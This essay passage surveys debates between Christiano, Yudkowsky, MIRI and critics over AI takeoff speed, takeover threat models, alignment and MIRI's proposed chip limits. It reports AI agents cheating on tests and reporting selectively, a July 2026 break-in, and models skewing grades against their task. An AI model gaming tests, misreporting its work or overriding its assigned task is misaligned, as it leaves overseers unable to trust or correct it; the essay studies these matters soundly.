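The olympiad forecasts became a public bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a "hard", or abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems in July 2025 and scored 35 out of 42. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost the bet.

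If the two forecasters had started with equal credibility, the result would make the odds two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. It is weaker evidence about sudden jumps than about how soon AI would be good at mathematics. Christiano noted beforehand that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about fields where many people had. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that earlier systems had solved problems of similar difficulty, and that the year's one "brutal" problem remained unsolved.

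### Learning before the critical try

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) begins with a long list of points on which he agrees. He thought AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that a takeover might look like an abrupt coup, and that AI might go from having a large effect on the world to making it unrecognisable in years or even months.

His most important disagreement was about how much people can learn before they build the first critically dangerous system. He agreed that they must align that system correctly on the first try, but he thought Yudkowsky often went from this to the claim that they could learn nothing useful beforehand. He argued that researchers can create small examples of deception, test ways of detecting it and see which ones fail. They lose if they can't solve deception, but if they can, they will be able to see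 the problems it would have hidden, so the late appearance of those problems adds little to the danger.

Christiano also denied that there is a crucial threshold at which AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expected AI to get gradually better at research, including alignment research. He thought that by the time it could double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up safety work greatly. This is a good objection to any argument that assumes self-improvement would speed up only capability research. But it assumes that companies will spend enough of their AI labour on safety and can tell good safety research from bad. Christiano thought checking research was much easier than producing it, while Yudkowsky doubted that people could check the most important plans of an AI smarter than themselves.

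Christiano did not find this wholly reassuring, because companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to act on the experimental results. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions to handle, but not much harder scientifically.

### The analogy with human evolution

Evolution is MIRI's only example of a blind process of improvement that produced general intelligence, and critics dispute how much it shows about AI. Christiano thought animal breeding was a closer comparison, because developers can choose which behaviour to reward. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably show those traits throughout the present range of human behaviour. He thought that if the cleverest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it might fail only at a level far above current human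 ability.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI lacks. People learn far more in a lifetime than natural selection can build into genes over the same period, but for most of prehistory nearly all of it was lost when they died. Once language and culture let each generation keep what the last had learned, human abilities rose sharply. AI developers already keep the results of all their training, so they have no comparable loss to fix.

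Soares had anticipated the cultural explanation and declined to argue the point at length. Yudkowsky replied to such objections that critics were setting aside the one observed case in favour of less relevant ones. Neither response answers Pope's argument that the observed case had a specific cause. AI agents now lose much of what they learn during a task when it ends. If they became able to keep and share it, that could produce a smaller version of the same jump, which would weaken Pope's argument.

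MIRI's fullest defence of the analogy is in Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Rob Bensinger agreed that engineers have many tools that evolution did not. He said the analogy illustrates a narrower point, that the link between what a training process rewards and what a much smarter mind finally wants is complicated and depends on accidents. He then restated the argument without evolution:

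1. Training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives that balance one another in the training situations.
2. Present AI systems show signs of such conflicting drives.
3. Developers' repairs cover up bad behaviour without removing its causes, so a safeguard may fail as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

This version is better because people can test it on real systems. Unlike the evolutionary version, it also makes MIRI's case depend on how well alignment methods improve. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. He set out both the case that alignment generalises further than capability and MIRI's opposite case, and ended up mostly pessimistic.

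### Criticism of the 2025 book

Collier (*More Was Possible*, 2025) objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a fast takeoff but hardly defends one. She argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fast, developers should get several chances to learn from systems that resemble the dangerous one. She thought only a radical break could justify the book's near-certainty that every plan will fail. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff.

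*Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) replies that the book's "it" refers to a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and that people may test many weaker systems but can fail with that one only once. Collier answered that she did not think gradual progress guaranteed safety, but that it gave a strong reason, which the book had not dealt with, to believe people might be fine.

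Bensinger added that the book's disaster story has a gradual takeoff, in which AI gets stuck at around human level. Collier had read the same chapters as a fast-takeoff story. Bensinger compared slow and fast takeoff to driving off cliffs 200 and 2,000 feet high, and said that alchemists with ten years instead of one would still have been unlikely to make gold. Both analogies depend on the assumption that researchers lack the basic understanding they need and will not gain it along the way, which Collier and Christiano dispute.

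Collier's other main complaint was that the conclusion had stayed the same even though the evidence had changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to write an AI's code by hand and expected its goals to change as it improved itself. The book describes neural networks that developers grow through training, yet reaches the same conclusion. She called the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The book uses the hostile "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a warning, for example, but leaves out that developers have since made such behaviour very rare. Bensinger replied that the change in technology had made matters worse, because developers now have almost no insight into why their systems pursue the goals they do.

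The philosopher William MacAskill argued that the book skips the most important period. In his view, people would first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use its help with the next one, and so on, so they would not have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. He also thought that people might be able to make deals with an AI whose goals differed from theirs if it was averse to risk and kept its promises. Bensinger replied that today's alignment work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it would stay insufficient, even with extra time and help from nearly human-level AI, and nobody in the exchange gave him a good answer.

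Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the book emphasises a much stronger claim than most of its recommendations require. Governments would have good reason to monitor AI companies and prepare for a halt if the chance of a takeover were 20%. MacAskill put the chance between 1% and 40%, called that high, and wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" response. He objected to the claims that disaster is nearly certain and that only a worldwide halt can make a real difference.

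### Have capabilities jumped?

So far, AI capabilities have mostly grown gradually. METR's time horizons have grown faster in recent years, but no system has gone from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take months in one step. Anthropic's Mythos models made a clear but limited jump. Collier notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein. AI systems have now spent years in that range, strong at some tasks and weak at others.

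The record therefore favours Christiano on the approach to superintelligence, but neither man on what happens there, because the evidence so far is consistent with a jump after years of smooth growth. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes one way this could happen, in which progress stays predictable while AI learns mainly from existing data, then leaps if AI becomes able to generate much better general data for itself. Alexander reports a related warning from Yudkowsky in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that progress may look smooth only in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot.

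Bensinger argues that a steady trend in test scores does not show where on the curve a dangerous ability will appear. That is correct, and it is a reason for caution even if progress is as smooth as Christiano expects.

### Does progress still depend on computing power?

Collier interprets MIRI's view as implying that an AI able to improve its own code would hardly need more chips. This has not happened. Leading training runs use tens of thousands of chips, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced came mostly from methods that work better at large scale. Because developers rely on big, visible data centres, a hidden project is less likely to overtake everyone else, and progress is easier to monitor.

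It gives much less protection against a company that already has the chips. Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of AI researchers used only computing power that OpenAI already has. Yudkowsky's example of a takeoff in 2021 involved giving a working AI a hundred times as many chips, so he thought computing power mattered.

### Do AI agents misbehave as MIRI predicted?

AI agents now do many things that their developers did not want. MIRI holds that training a system to succeed does not reliably give it the intended goals, and that better reasoning gives it more ways to get round the rules. The cheating and selective reporting in the tests described earlier support this view, as does the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

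A reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes complained that the book never shows why a capable AI must want anything, but he later reported a result that might count against this complaint. According to his *Book Review*, Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would. They apparently let concern for the author override the task, which looks like a preference, though a familiar and rather kindly one rather than an alien goal.

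Much of the other misbehaviour is also easy to understand, since an agent that cheats on a test usually does so to raise its score. People discovered these faults in systems too weak to take over the world, which fits Christiano's forecast that researchers could study the problem in advance. The discoveries do not show that the repairs would work in a much more capable system, and the record would not include a system that hid its faults perfectly.

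The record cannot show whether MIRI is right that there will be no second try. People survived the July break-in and can learn from it, as Christiano would expect. MIRI would answer that the agents involved could not have killed everyone, so the critical try has not yet come.

### MIRI's turn to policy

In an ostensible April Fool's Day joke in 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his explanation that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He thought then that an agreement among the most powerful governments and companies would only delay disaster, unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. He believed somebody would have to use an aligned AI to stop all the others, which would take enough power to, for example, destroy the world's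 AI chips.

In January 2024 MIRI had a more conventional plan, which put policy first, communication with the public second and research third. It aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. This reverses the strategy that usually goes with MIRI's forecast. Alexander explained in 2022 that people who expect a sudden takeoff have reason to work out the technical details in advance, while those who expect a gradual one have more reason to work on governments. MIRI still expects the technical problem to be decisive but no longer expects anyone to solve it in time.

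The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A summary that MacAskill had an AI model write adds a treaty to gather and monitor computing power, a ban on research that makes AI more capable, and, if necessary, action against data centres that break the rules.

The limit is far below the tens of thousands of chips that some training runs use, but better algorithms would gradually make small clusters more dangerous. Suppose a system takes 20,000 chips to train today. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, eight of the same chips could train it in the same time after about seven years. At the rate of 1.5-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues give for small-scale training, this would take about 19 years. An effective ban on research would lengthen both periods and so allow a much higher chip limit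 at first, but research is far harder to detect than a data centre.

Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations think the proposals are impossible to implement and would ruin the world economy if implemented. MacAskill also thinks a ban is extremely unlikely. He argues that if governments carried one out badly, it could stop the leading companies while others caught up, leaving more competitors when development resumed. He also met a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but refused, because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered that a dumb idea.

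In 2021, Christiano thought an abrupt takeoff very likely if people held back from using AI in AI research and then changed their minds. A halt that failed after several years could lead to such a takeoff, particularly if chips kept improving in the meantime.

Bensinger answers that the alternative is worse. He argues that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing unless they had no other way out, and then they would at least say loudly how desperate the situation was. This is a good argument for building the means to stop AI development, and MacAskill accepts that much. He considers the option to slow AI down extremely valuable and denies that he opposes monitoring chips.

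They disagree about using that option now. MacAskill leans slightly towards faster development now, partly because an intelligence explosion that began while chips were scarcer would be slower and not go as far. That reasoning depends on how much a chip shortage limits AI research, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this gave opposite results.
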